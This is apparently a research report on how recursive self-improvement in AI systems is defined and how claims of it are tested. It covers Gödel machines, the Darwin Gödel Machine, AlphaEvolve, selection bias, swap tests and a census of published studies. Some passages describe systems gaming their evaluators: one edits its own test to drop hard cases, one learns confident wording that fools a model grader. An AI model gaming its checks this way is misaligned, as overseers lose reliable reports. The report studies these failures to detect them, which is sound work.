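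Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, gave self-improvement an exact mathematical form in *Gödel Machines*, first published in 2003. A Gödel machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own software and whatever it knows about its surroundings. It also has a utility function, a formula for how well it is doing. One part of its software, the proof searcher, systematically goes through possible proofs and rewrites of that software. When it finds a proof that a rewrite will increase utility, the machine carries out that rewrite.

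The proof must also show that rewriting now is better than continuing to search for alternatives, which is why Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal. Any part of the code can be rewritten, and in *2006* (2007), his outline of AI's history and future, he notes that a rewrite may even destroy the proof searcher.

A Gödel machine's guarantee holds only if its axioms are correct, and useful proofs are hard to find. Nobody can write down axioms about a hospital's future patients that would let the machine prove that new weights will find more bleeds. A Gödel machine running the head-scan software might search for years without changing anything.

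*The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) defines a self-improving AI as one that understands its own behaviour and can change itself to improve. This definition requires understanding instead of proof. Stephen Omohundro was building such systems at his company, whose site, Self-Aware Systems (2007), adds that such a system has models of its program, its hardware and the logic it reasons with. Omohundro's talk contrasts self-improvement with evolution, using the example of a bird that attacked its reflection in a car bumper for hours a day over a month. Evolution would remove that habit only after many generations of birds had lived among bumpers, whereas a self-improving system would look for such flaws in itself before they caused trouble.

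| Account | What changes | Must the improver get better? | What justifies a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | A new machine takes over from its designer | Yes, because better machines design better ones | Not specified |
| Gödel machine | Any part of the machine's own code | Not required, but possible | A proof |
| Omohundro | Any aspect of the system | Not required | The system's understanding of itself |
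| Yampolskiy, recursive level | The underlying method, repeatedly | Yes, and without diminishing returns | A proof or a test |

The accounts differ on whether a system counts as self-improving if it trains an entirely new model and then shuts down. This is Good's central case, but it does not fit Omohundro's definition because the old system never changed itself. Yampolskiy notes that if a system replaces most of its code, it is no longer clear what "self" refers to. He suggests reading "recursive self-improvement" as "recursive source-code improvement", in which one system builds another that is better at achieving the same goals.

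A system that learns by blind trial and error, keeping whatever scores well, may improve for years without understanding anything about itself. Omohundro's definition would therefore exclude it, while Yampolskiy's weak level would include it.

Recent definitions for language models are looser. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, require only that the loop runs without continuous human supervision and that each round builds on earlier ones. Their definition allows outside verifiers and teacher models, and the improver can stay the same. The head-scan software with the tightened gate would qualify. Luo and colleagues are much stricter and call a system recursive only if the improver, once improved, also helps to produce its own next improvement.

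This report's definition of recursive self-improvement lies between these. It requires the improver to change and to become better at producing improvements. It drops Yampolskiy's condition about diminishing returns because a tester can check whether an improver got better between March and June, but can't show that its gains will never shrink.

### What improves, and who checks

Chen and colleagues' July 2026 survey of 1,250 papers replaces this single scale with two questions, one of which is what the system improves. The right-hand column of the table gives an example for the head-scan software.

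| What improves | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in use | 393 | The software writes itself instructions after a mistake |
| Weights, in a training phase | 340 | It retrains on scans that it has labelled itself |
| The evaluator | 318 | It revises the test that decides which version is better |
| The research process | 139 | It chooses training methods to try and runs the experiments |

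The other 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. The counts are approximate because one person sorted the papers, mostly with keyword rules. They also exclude laboratories' unpublished work.

The other question is who validates a change. A person may review each change or audit the results of an automatic check, or nobody may review anything. Chen and colleagues place nearly all the papers in the middle group, which includes both people who audit outcomes and people who decide whether a version goes into use. Only the second kind of oversight keeps a product under human control in the sense used here.

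The main distinction Chen and colleagues draw is between bounded self-refinement and open-ended recursive self-improvement. A bounded system improves against a fixed external evaluator, and its progress tends to level off. An open-ended system also changes the criteria or mechanisms by which it improves, without a fixed external standard to constrain it.

This distinction is separate from the one between a fixed and a changing improver. A system might rewrite its whole training program and still have to pass a test that it cannot alter. If the new program produced better improvements, the system would be recursive in the sense used here, but its progress would still depend on that test.

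### Why the evaluator limits both

Suppose the head-scan software must pass a test with 200 scans, and the radiologists who prepared the test labelled 10 of them wrongly. A version that diagnosed every patient correctly would match 190 labels and score 95%. A version that scores 97% matches 194, so it must have repeated at least four of the radiologists' mistakes. Any score above 95% requires repeating some of these mistakes, but an automatic gate would still approve versions for scoring higher.

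How far a system can improve itself depends on the kind of evaluator it uses. Chen and colleagues rank proof checkers as the most reliable, followed by tests that run a program, then learned judges such as other AI models, and finally a model's confidence in its own answers. They find that stronger self-improvement tends to go with more reliable evaluators, though they present this as a pattern in the papers, not a measured law. More reliable evaluators also cover fewer tasks. For example, a computer can check a proof but has no comparable way to check whether a research question was worth asking.

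Even a correct evaluator may not keep a loop stable. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment that trained a model to write code, using software that rewarded only programs that worked. The model's success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero.

Letting the system revise its evaluator removes the fixed ceiling but makes the score harder to interpret. If version E could edit its own test, it might drop the thin bleeds it usually misses, or scans that radiologists had labelled wrongly. Either edit would raise its score, so the score alone would not show which edit it had made.

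A-Evolve-Training, a system described by Chen and colleagues, ran into a milder version of this problem. Over several weeks, it handled the later training of a 30-billion-parameter language model without human involvement. Its internal score reached record highs while its score on an external measure stayed flat. The system responded by treating very high internal scores as evidence against a candidate. This correction is impressive, but the system could make it only because it had an external result to compare with.

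Other researchers revise the evaluator on purpose. The *Red Queen Gödel Machine* develops agents and their evaluators together. Its rationale is that a fixed test stops being informative as the agents improve. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether such systems avoid the problem or only move it to whatever evaluates the evaluator.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and others introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025). It replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with tests and works on coding agents, which write software. Each iteration has four steps.

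1. **Parent selection.** The software picks one or more agents from an archive of earlier ones.
2. **Code change.** Each parent edits its own code, as it would any other programming task, and so produces a child.
3. **Test.** The child attempts the tasks in a coding benchmark, where automatic tests check whether its programs work.
4. **Archive.** The software adds some children to the archive and discards the others.

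The archive lets the search continue from more than one agent. Suppose an agent solves 40 tasks out of 100, and its child has a new tool for searching files but solves only 38. A rule that kept only the best agent would discard the child. If the child stays in the archive, its offspring might use the tool properly and solve 50.

In this design, the agent is part of the learner when it solves benchmark tasks and part of the improver when it edits its own code. The design could therefore become recursive, because an agent that gets better at the tasks may also get better at editing its code. The system cannot change the rest of the improver, which selects parents and maintains the archive, and *Darwin Godel Machine* leaves such changes for future work.

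The design relies on the assumption that solving benchmark tasks and improving an agent require the same skill. Yampolskiy cites Chalmers's warning about a "correlation obstacle", in which the abilities a system increases may have nothing to do with designing better software. For example, an agent might get better at fixing small bugs in well-known programs, which would help little with redesigning its own memory.

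A rising score doesn't by itself show that an agent has become better at improving itself. Suppose the best agent's score climbs from 30% to 50% over many iterations. The original agent might also have reached 50% if it had made all the edits itself and had enough attempts. A control run could test this by using the original agent as the editor throughout, with the same archive, tests and budget. If the full system beats this control, the changes to the editor probably helped, though a swap test of the early and late editors would be more direct. A second control, with the archive removed, would show how much of the gain came from keeping several lines of agents.

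By the definitions used here, the Darwin Gödel Machine is self-improving if its scores rise on tasks it has not used to choose between agents. Its mechanism is partly recursive because it changes part of its own improver. The claim that the new improver is better is separate and requires the comparisons above. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the system is close to the bounded side because of its benchmark.

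Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) reach a stricter verdict in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They place nearly all current systems at Yampolskiy's weak level, and wrote in July 2026 that no deployed system had convincingly reached the recursive level. They note that the Darwin Gödel Machine still depends on outside benchmarks and human-written criteria. That dependence limits how far it can improve, but the system may still have become better at editing its own code.

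*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Hyperagents and the Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, also searches through programs, but it usually improves programs other than its own. Chen and colleagues place it in a line of work that combines language models with evolutionary search. A person supplies a problem and an automatic way to score solutions. The language model proposes changes to a program, the evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the search builds further proposals on the more promising versions.

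This works well when a computer can measure what matters. If the aim is a faster routine for multiplying matrices, the evaluator can check that the answers are right and time the program. The language model can propose a hundred bad ideas for each good one without doing harm, because the bad ones score poorly.

Chen and colleagues call AlphaEvolve the clearest existing example of AI output feeding into AI development. They list three kinds of AlphaEvolve result that Google used in its own AI infrastructure: faster routines for matrix multiplication, better scheduling of work in data centres, and simpler circuits for AI chips. Matrix multiplication takes up much of a neural network's computing time. If it took 40% of the time in a training run and a new routine cut that by a tenth, the run would finish 4% sooner.

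Such a saving makes the next model cheaper to train, but the model is more capable only if someone uses the saving for more training. While it works, AlphaEvolve may produce 10,000 versions of a scheduling program, but its own language model, method of proposing code and selection rules stay the same. By the definitions used here, AlphaEvolve on its own is a fixed improver of other software, not a self-improving system.

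The classification could change if the system were defined to include everything around AlphaEvolve. The faster routines it produces could help to train a better language model, which engineers could put into the next AlphaEvolve. This loop goes beyond the extra memory that Yampolskiy excludes, because AlphaEvolve helps to design better components. But the loop depends on people to decide which results to use, what to train and when to upgrade. Yampolskiy calls such arrangements "indirect" recursive improvement, as opposed to the direct kind, in which the system makes every change itself.

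Chen and colleagues caution that a good result may owe more to the engineers who designed the search than to the language model. In studies of similar systems, better search software could make up for a smaller model.

### Two meanings at the laboratories

AI laboratories now use "recursive self-improvement" to mean two different things. In 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic used it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Later that year, Clark called this the "maximalist" version and contrasted it with a "prosaic" one, "a compounding speedup of the productivity of the AI labs themselves". Cunningham quotes both passages.

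The maximalist version resembles Good's idea because the successor may share no code with the system that designed it. As a definition, though, it specifies only who does the work. If a model designed its successor without help, but the successor was no better at research and took just as long to design the next one, the laboratory would have automated its engineers' work without improving the process. This would not be recursive self-improvement in the sense used here, which also requires the successor to be a better designer.

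In the more ordinary sense of recursive self-improvement, development gets faster with each new model, whether people or AI systems do the work. Suppose a laboratory takes 12 months to develop a model, and each new model makes its staff 1.5 times as fast as they were before. The next three models take 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months. If only the first model had produced a speedup, every later model would have taken 8 months, which would be a lasting gain in productivity but not a compounding one.

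Even a compounding speedup is limited by the work that models cannot accelerate. If half of the original 12 months is spent waiting for computers to finish training runs, the times become 10, 8.7 and 7.8 months, and never fall below 6. Chen and colleagues cite an economic study of four laboratories that tried to estimate how serious this constraint is. One version of its analysis found that research labour could substitute for computing power, which would let the speedup continue. The other, which accounted for the size of the largest training runs, found that laboratories need both.

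A common objection is that the prosaic version isn't self-improvement while people still choose the research. A laboratory's models would not get better without its staff. Yampolskiy raised the objection in 2015 about scientists who use better software tools to build better AI. The scientists themselves "remain unenhanced", he wrote, so no single part of the arrangement is improving itself. Luo and colleagues also don't count a designer's growing expertise as recursion in the system.

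The reply is that the self-improving system may be the whole laboratory, including its staff, models and computers. The laboratory produces a better model, uses it for research, and so becomes better at producing models. People choose the experiments, but on this view they are part of the system, just as the proof searcher is part of a Gödel machine. Yampolskiy allows for hybrids of people and AI, and Luo and colleagues accept that a loop that learns can still include human correction and approval.

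This reply is valid, but it makes the term very broad. A factory that uses its lathes to build more precise lathes would also qualify, as would a company that spends its profits on training its managers. The reply also changes what a laboratory can claim. A laboratory may be getting faster at building AI without having an AI that improves itself, and under the definition used here, it cannot claim to have one as long as people choose each change.

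People's share of the work can shrink gradually, so the objection may weaken gradually too. Ajeya Cotra's *Six Milestones for AI Automation* (2026) defines two useful milestones. A field reaches "adequacy" when AI could just barely keep producing results without any people, and "parity" when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing all the people. Before adequacy, a laboratory's improvement loop stops without its staff, so only the organisation can be said to improve itself. After adequacy, the AI could continue the loop alone, even if people still chose every experiment.

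## What evidence each claim needs

A claim that a program or a whole laboratory has improved rests on a comparison. The maker of version E could claim that the software adjusts, that it keeps its gains, or that it gains in every round. The maker could also claim that the process works each time someone runs it, that the improver has become better, or that the improver's gains are growing. Each claim needs a different comparison, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence of another.

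### Six claims and two schemes

Han and colleagues grade evidence on four levels. At L0, feedback changes the current attempt, but the change disappears at the reset. At L1, experience improves performance on later, independent attempts. At L2, the system revises part of its own improver, keeps the revision and uses it for later updates. At L3, a controlled test shows that the revised improver produces larger gains than the old one.

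Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, list five claims. C1, the only one about the product, is that the final system is better than the initial one. The other four are about the process: gains accumulate (C2), they recur when someone repeats the run (C3), the improver gets better (C4), and the improver's gains themselves grow (C5).

| Claim | Comparison that would establish it | Result often mistaken for it | Han | Chen |
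|---|---|---|---|---|
| It adjusts | The same cases with the adjustment on and off | Outputs that vary by chance or after a new release | L0 | – |
| It retains what it gained | The first and latest versions, after a reset, on held-out cases | A rise in the score that the software uses to choose versions | L1 | C1 |
| It gains round after round | Every retained version on one fixed held-out set | One good result at the end | L1 | C2 |
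| The process works when repeated | Two or more complete runs from the same start | Repeated tests of one finished system | – | C3 |
| The improver has become better | A swap test | A better product, or an improver that can edit itself | L3 | C4 |
| Improver gains are growing | A series of swap tests | Scores that rise faster and faster | – | C5 |

The schemes agree most closely on the improver, where L3 and C4 require nearly the same experiment. L1 and C1 overlap, but L1 requires that the gain came from experience and survives a reset, while C1 requires an independent test with the same evaluation budget for both versions. A product that engineers rewrote by hand could therefore meet C1 but not L1.

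L2 has no counterpart among the five claims. Version E reaches it as soon as its new rule for choosing scans governs a later update, even if the rule is poor. Chen, Zhu and Zheng record such changes as a feature of the mechanism instead. Han and colleagues have no separate level for repeatability or growing gains, though they ask for repeated runs as a control.

The five claims don't build on one another, unlike Han and colleagues' levels. A process can reliably produce a gain by the end without producing one in every round, and a later improver can be better than an earlier one even if the product has stopped improving. The order in the table is therefore only a rough guide to how much evidence each claim needs. A maker needs the right evidence for each claim it makes, so one that claims only a better product needs only the evidence for that.

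The claim that a system adjusts is the easiest to support, because a log of changes can be enough. For version B, running a month of scans with the formula switched off would also show how much the adjustment affects the alarms. A claim of retention is harder to support, because makers often have only a development score, which the software uses to select the versions it keeps. Chen, Zhu and Zheng contrast this with an audit, a test whose results are not used in that selection. The development score can rise a good deal without the system getting any better.

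### How selection creates a false gain

Suppose version E tries 99 changes to itself, none of which makes any difference, so that every version has a true accuracy of 80%. The software scores each version on 400 cases and keeps a change if its score beats the current version's. Chance moves each score up or down, with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02

or 2 percentage points.

The software keeps a change only if its score is the highest so far. The first change has to beat one earlier score, which it does with a probability of 1/2. The second has to beat two, with a probability of 1/3, and the 99th has to beat 99, with a probability of 1/100. The expected number of accepted changes is therefore

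1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The version in use at the end has the highest of 100 scores. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest score is on average 2.51 standard errors above the true value, or about 5 points here. The maker would see about four successive improvements and a rise from 80% to 85%, although the system had not improved. An unbiased audit with new cases would, on average, show no gain.

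The false gain depends on how many candidate changes the software scores. If it scored 1,000 useless changes, it would accept 6.5 on average and report a gain of about 6.5 points. A test with four times as many cases would halve the false gain.

This calculation, from Chen, Zhu and Zheng, assumes that the errors in the 100 scores are independent, as if each version were tested on newly drawn cases. Most real loops reuse the same cases, so the scores of versions that give mostly the same answers have correlated errors. If the correlation were 0.75, the software would still accept 4.2 changes on average, but the false gain would halve to 2.5 points. If every version gave identical answers, all the scores would tie and the software would accept no changes. Requiring a minimum margin also reduces the number of accepted changes.

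Five points is a reference value, and the false gain can be larger. If the software writes changes to fix the test cases it got wrong, later versions will fit those particular cases.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in real loops. Small language models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type, and the software kept any rewrite that scored better on a reused test. With 16 test items, the final score on that test was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In related runs, most rewrites after the first did harm, and only 4% to 39%, depending on the setting, improved on the instruction they would have replaced.

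A lucky score may also block real improvements. If the current version scores 85% but its true accuracy is 80%, a candidate with a true accuracy of 83% will usually score lower. Hu and Tang call this possibility lock-in, though their experiments don't show how many real improvements it blocks.

The number of accepted changes is weak evidence of improvement. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of an AI research agent and keeps the rewrites that score best. Its main run accepted seven of 99 proposals, and two further runs accepted two and four. The average, 4.3, is almost exactly what useless changes would produce under the independence assumption, though the comparison is loose because some proposals crashed and received no score. The final agent also beat the original on all four outside benchmarks,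 which is stronger evidence because those benchmarks never influenced the run.

### Guarding against selection error

The simplest way to remove the bias from selection is to test the first and last versions on held-out items. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 64 held-out items removed the bias on average, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. Only more items or more runs reduce that noise.

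The maker can estimate the false gain with a null run, which uses the same loop and the same number of candidates but shuffles the feedback so that the software cannot learn from it. If the measured gain is 7 points in the real loop and 5 in the null run, selection could account for most of the 7 points.

A stricter acceptance rule can prevent many bad changes. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identifies three causes of false acceptance: picking the best of several candidates, testing over many rounds, and writing later candidates in response to earlier results on the same test. Standard corrections for multiple tests address the first two but not the third, because they assume nobody used earlier results to design the candidates.

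Their method, REUSE, reports to the software only which candidate it accepted in each round, if any, not the scores, so the test can influence later candidates only through the sequence of decisions. REUSE divides a total error allowance, such as 5%, among all possible sequences. With eight candidates per round, there are about 80 million possible sequences with three acceptances in the first 99 rounds, so later candidates need much stronger evidence. If a candidate and the current version disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 test cases, the smallest gain the test can reliably detect, by Sun and colleagues' formula, is about 1.2 percentage points in the first round and 2.7 in round 100 after three acceptances.

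In 200-round experiments on classifying forest cover, REUSE accepted no false improvements, while up to 20.7% of the changes other methods accepted were false improvements. It ended within 0.04 points of the best alternatives. But the experiments used tests with 2,000 or 10,000 cases, and a hospital with only 400 labelled scans would often have to reject real improvements.

### When the final grader shares the errors

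Testing on new cases doesn't show that a system has improved if the grader makes the same mistakes on them. Suppose a language model grades the head-scan software's written reports during development and gives higher scores to confident wording. The software learns to sound confident, and its score rises. If the same model then grades reports on new patients, the score will rise there too, even if the reports are no more accurate.

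Chen, Zhu and Zheng express this with two quantities. The development grader's bias, b, is how far it systematically overrates a system. The final grader shares a proportion λ of that bias. If its other errors average out, then

audited gain − true gain = λ × (b at the end − b at the start)

λ is 0 if the final grader does not share the bias and 1 if it shares the bias fully.

An experiment in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how large the bias can become. Language models were trained on their own judgments of their answers to school mathematics problems, with step-by-step reasoning suppressed. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%, so the judge's bias grew from 52 to 74 points. An audit would report a false gain of 22 points with λ at 1, and of 11 points with λ at 0.5.

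Using a different company's model as the final grader may not solve the problem. In Zhou's experiment, a strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the errors that the training produced. Stronger judges did not remove the problem either.

To estimate λ, the tester needs a reference whose errors are unrelated to the development grader's bias. For software that writes code, the tester can get one by running the code. For the head-scan software, later scans or findings from surgery could show whether a patient had a bleed. A second group of radiologists would help less if they had trained at the same hospital and misread the same faint calcifications. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also recommend checking the grader on outputs from the end of the run, since the software may have learned by then to produce errors that the grader misses.

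### Gains over rounds and over runs

Even a trustworthy final test doesn't show whether a system improved steadily. Suppose version E starts with a held-out accuracy of 80% and scores 86%, 85%, 84% and 83% after four successive rounds. It ends 3 points above where it started, but it improved only in the first round and then declined. A claim of steady gains requires audits at rounds the maker chose in advance, because a maker who picks them afterwards can leave out the bad ones.

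These intermediate audits must not guide later updates. If engineers see the 84% and change the training method in response, the audit becomes part of development, even if the software never has access to the cases. Han and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a final set of cases sealed until the improvement procedure and the plan for analysing it are fixed.

One successful run may also have been lucky. To show that the process works repeatedly, the maker has to restart the whole loop from the same point several times and audit each result. If three runs gain 6, 1 and −1 points, the average gain is 2 points, and one of the three runs makes the software worse. Testing the software from the first run five times would give a more precise estimate of that run's gain but no information about the other two.

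The rounds of one run can't substitute for separate runs, because each version inherits much from the one before. For this reason, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends estimating uncertainty across independent runs. The maker also has to state whether it is estimating the average gain or the chance of any gain. Two runs that both show a gain give only a rough estimate of either.

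Repeating a run can take a long time. One AIDE² run took eight days. A maker that cannot do more runs can still report what happened in one. A product that learns in use may provide repetitions with little extra effort. If 40 hospitals start with identical copies of version D, their results after six months show how much the outcome varies, although some of the variation will come from differences between their patients.

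Even a repeatable gain may come more from extra computing time than from the loop. If version E used 1,000 hours of computing, the maker should also try a simpler method for 1,000 hours, such as training many variants of the original and choosing the best. If the simpler method does as well, the software has still improved, but the loop has added nothing beyond the effect of the extra computing time.

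### Why a run's history cannot show a better improver

Suppose version E's improver adds 1 point in January and 8 points in June. The improver may have become better, or the June learner may have been easier to improve, since the learner also changed between the two months.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng illustrate this with two states of a learner, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver gains 0.1 starting from A and 0.8 starting from B. For the head-scan software, A could be a version with untrained weights, and B a version with good weights but a bug that blanks most scans. Training the weights would take many rounds, whereas fixing the bug might take one.

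| | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver | 0.1, observed | 0.8, never observed |
| Later improver | 0.1, never observed | 0.8, observed |

In the run, the earlier improver works only on A and the later one only on B. The later improver looks better by 0.7, although the two are equally good. The same observations would fit if the later improver really was better and would have gained 0.8 from A as well. The two cases differ only in the unobserved cells.

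Repeating the run would not help if the earlier improver always worked on A and the later one always worked on B. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove this for any process in which the learner's state determines which improver works on it. Chance can sometimes pair different improvers with the same state, which would supply some of the missing information. Matching learners by score is not enough, because A and B are different states that both score zero.

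Monthly gains can also understate the improver's progress. As the head-scan software approaches perfect accuracy, it has less room to improve, so an improver that has become better may still add less each month.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, found a similar pattern in real agents. They had seven language models, the improvers, rewrite an agent's skills, instructions or memory, and paired them with different models as learners. On each benchmark, every pair started with the same harness, tasks and budget. When scores were averaged over the same three learners, the best and worst improvers differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark.

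The choice of learner mattered far more. On a software engineering benchmark, the largest gain was 2.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 19.3 points for Qwen3-235B. Someone who saw one improver only with Claude and another only with Qwen might credit the second with an advantage of almost 17 points, most of which would come from the learner. These improvers were different models, but comparing earlier and later versions of one system raises the same problem.

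### The swap test

A swap test fills in the missing cells. For version E, it has four steps.

1. The tester saves the January and June improvers and prevents both from changing further.
2. Each improver receives an identical copy of one learner, with the same weights, memory and skills.
3. Each works on its copy with the same budget.
4. An independent grader tests both resulting learners on held-out cases.

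If G is the gain that an improver produces from the shared start, the result is

ΔG = G(June improver) − G(January improver)

The tester then repeats the comparison, preferably with several starting learners, because the June improver may work well only with the learner it developed alongside.

According to Chen, Zhu and Zheng, *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared an updated improver with the original by using each to improve a copy of the same system, with the same budget and sealed data. The updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9, so the estimated gain from updating the improver is 2.3 points for that starting system and budget.

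AIDE² had a less clear result. Srikanth and colleagues compared two improvers in six new runs that all started with the same learner. Three runs used an agent discovered midway through the main run, and three used the human-engineered agent that had driven the main run. The average final scores were 0.780 for the discovered improver and 0.782 for the human-engineered one. The discovered improver got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the other, but the runs varied too much to show that it was faster, and they call the result inconclusive. The scores also come from the benchmark used to choose between versions, so the test lacked a separate audit.

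ΔG can be positive even when both improvers make the learner worse. If the January improver makes the learner 3 points worse and the June improver makes it 1 point worse, ΔG is +2. Han and colleagues therefore require the new improver both to make the learner better and to outperform the old one.

### Equal budgets and equal data

Equal budgets must cover more than computing time. Han and colleagues list training and checking computation, human time, energy, robot time, the number of interactions and the number of resets. They recommend giving each improver the same limit on each item and reporting what it used. If the June improver needs two weeks of radiologists' time and the January improver needs two days, equal computing time doesn't make the comparison fair. Resources used on candidates that the improver tried and rejected also count.

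The tester must also decide whether to give both improvers the same data. Doing so shows which improver uses the data better, while letting each collect its own data within the same limits also tests how well it chooses what to collect. Version E's main change was a new rule for choosing scans, so giving both improvers the same training batch would hide any benefit from that rule.

A swap test does not show who made the improver better. If an engineer wrote a new training program that beat the old one by 5 points, that would be a real improver gain but not self-improvement. To claim recursive self-improvement as defined here, the maker also needs the evidence for L2, which is dated records showing that the system made the revision itself and then used it.

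### How freezing the improver differs

Many experiments test whether letting the improver change gives better results over a whole run. They compare a full run in which the improver can change with one in which it stays fixed, like the control run suggested for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

This comparison and a swap test can give different results, because the two runs soon produce different learners. Suppose the run with the changing improver ends at 90% and the frozen one at 85%. An early revision may have moved the learner into a state like B, from which any improver would have gained a lot. The ability to change was then useful, but a swap test might still show no difference between the January and June improvers. Conversely, if the system used too much of its budget revising itself, its run could end below the frozen one even though the June improver does better in the swap test.

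Luo and colleagues describe a third comparison, in which the tester keeps the improver but withholds what it learned from earlier repairs. If version E keeps notes on which selection rules worked, the tester could run its improver with and without those notes. The difference in results would show how much the notes contribute, which neither a swap test nor a frozen run can isolate.

### Showing that improver gains are growing

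Recursive self-improvement, as defined here, requires a better improver but not accelerating gains. A maker that claims acceleration needs several swap tests over a stated period. For example, it could save the improver every three months and apply each saved version to the same learner with the same budget.

| Improver saved in | Gain, first case | Gain, second case |
|---|---|---|
| January | 4 points | 4 points |
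| April | 5 points | 6 points |
| July | 7 points | 7 points |
| October | 10 points | 7.5 points |

The improver gets better throughout in both cases, but its gains grow only in the first, from 1 point to 2 and then 3. The maker must say in advance which quantity it expects to grow, and it must also report the total cost. A development score that rises faster each month isn't enough evidence, since the software may be scoring more candidates or working on a learner that is easier to improve.

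Even growing gains would not show that the improver was helping to improve itself, because engineers might be upgrading it. Luo and colleagues propose a test in which the improver revises itself once with everything it has learned from earlier repairs and once without that knowledge. The revision made with the knowledge must produce better learners than both the other revision and the unrevised improver.

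### What safety-critical use adds

All these comparisons can use averages, which may hide serious harm. Suppose a held-out test includes 1,000 patients with bleeds, 900 adults and 100 children, and the old version finds 90% of the bleeds in each group. The new version finds 94% of the adults' bleeds and 70% of the children's. Overall sensitivity rises from 90% to 91.6%, but missed bleeds in children triple from 10 to 30.

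A hospital therefore needs separate results for each important group and for difficult conditions such as blurred scans, and it needs to set a minimum acceptable result for each. It also needs enough cases in each group. With 100 children and a true sensitivity of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a moderate decline.

Each earlier ability also needs its own minimum score. *MetaRSI / RSI2* gives its system an objective that subtracts penalties for lost abilities, for cost and for any gap between the working score and the sealed-test score. This is better than rewarding the gain alone, but a large enough gain can still outweigh a lost ability. If new skills add 8 points and the loss of an old one subtracts 5, the total is still positive. A hospital that relies on the old skill should reject the update regardless of the total.

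Testers have to check for such losses in the whole product, not just the model. Han and colleagues point out that a system can lose an ability even when its weights stay the same, for example because a new memory entry overrides it or the software stops selecting the right skill. Restoring the old weights would not fix this, so the maker may have to restore matching versions of the model, memory and tools together.

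Testing software only at the start and end of a period doesn't show how well it worked for patients treated in between. Suppose version D's weekly sensitivity over six weeks is 90%, 90%, 78%, 85%, 93% and 94%. It ends 4 points higher than it began, but in the third week it missed more than one bleed in five. Software that keeps learning while it is used on patients therefore needs continuous measurement, a record of which version handled each case, and a limit at which updating stops.

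A period without serious errors may be less reassuring than it seems. If the true rate of serious errors is 1%, there is about a 5% chance of seeing none in 300 independent cases. If the software changed every day for a month, those 300 cases would be only about ten per version, far too few to show that any one version was safe.

Human supervision and automatic backups can also conceal a decline. If radiologists catch the software's mistakes before they affect patients, the absence of harm reflects the combined performance of the software and the radiologists. Han and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how often a person or backup had to intervene. If radiologists overruled the software 5 times in January and 40 times in June on similar numbers of scans, the software may have become less safe even though no patient was harmed.

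## How well published claims of self-improvement are supported

Few researchers who claim recursive self-improvement have run the comparisons needed to support their strongest claims. Chen, Zhu and Zheng, who set out claims C1 to C5, also counted how often published studies test them.

### The October 2026 census

A search of the preprint server arXiv for records up to 17 October 2026 found 173 whose title or abstract contained "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. Of these, 106 had appeared since 1 September, so the census mostly describes very recent work. Removing surveys, position papers, pure theory and anything else that did not run and evaluate an improvement loop left 114 eligible studies, including those whose loops failed. In 90 of the 114, the researchers call their own system recursively self-improving.

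The team recorded 30 items for each study, such as whether the final test used tasks that had not been used to choose between versions. An AI assistant read the full texts and proposed a code for each item. A person then coded a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the assistant's codes. The two disagreed on 177 of 900 codes, and a third reader, who did not know which codes were the assistant's, sided with the person 174 times. The assistant's codes therefore matched only 81% of the final codes. Outside this sample, people checked only the codes for comparisons between improvers.

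The right-hand column below covers the 29 sampled studies that remained eligible. Seven of them mention recursive self-improvement only as a motivation.

| What the study reports | Census, 90 studies | Human-checked sample, 29 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Some test beyond the development tasks | 90% | 83% |
| A test on tasks unused for any selection | 60% | 41% |
| Audits at several points in a run | 43% | 45% |
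| Audits of two or more complete runs | 22% | 14% |
| A comparison with another method on an equal budget | 37% | 34% |
| A null control, such as shuffled feedback | 19% | 28% |
| A wider scope than it tested | 30% | 55% |

The assistant credited too many studies with independent tests and missed many that described a wider scope than they had tested, so the 60% figure is probably too high. The sample is small, though, and its 41% is compatible with a true share anywhere from 26% to 59%. The shortage of repeated runs is clearer. Among the 22 sampled studies that call their own system recursive, 45% used an independent test and 14% audited two or more runs.

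In the full census, 73% of studies report a single run or don't say how many they did. Cost is part of the reason, since one run may involve training several models. Of the 90 studies, 45 claim that gains accumulate, but only 27 of those audited more than one point during the process.

Some of the researchers' own results show why such tests matter. ECG-RSI, a system that reads heart traces, cut its error rate on the cases it used for feedback from 39.6% to 21.3% over three rounds. But its gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.1 points in the first round to 3.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third, when its scores on three of the benchmarks fell. In another project, MedForge-RSI, the best result from a single run often did not recur in other runs.

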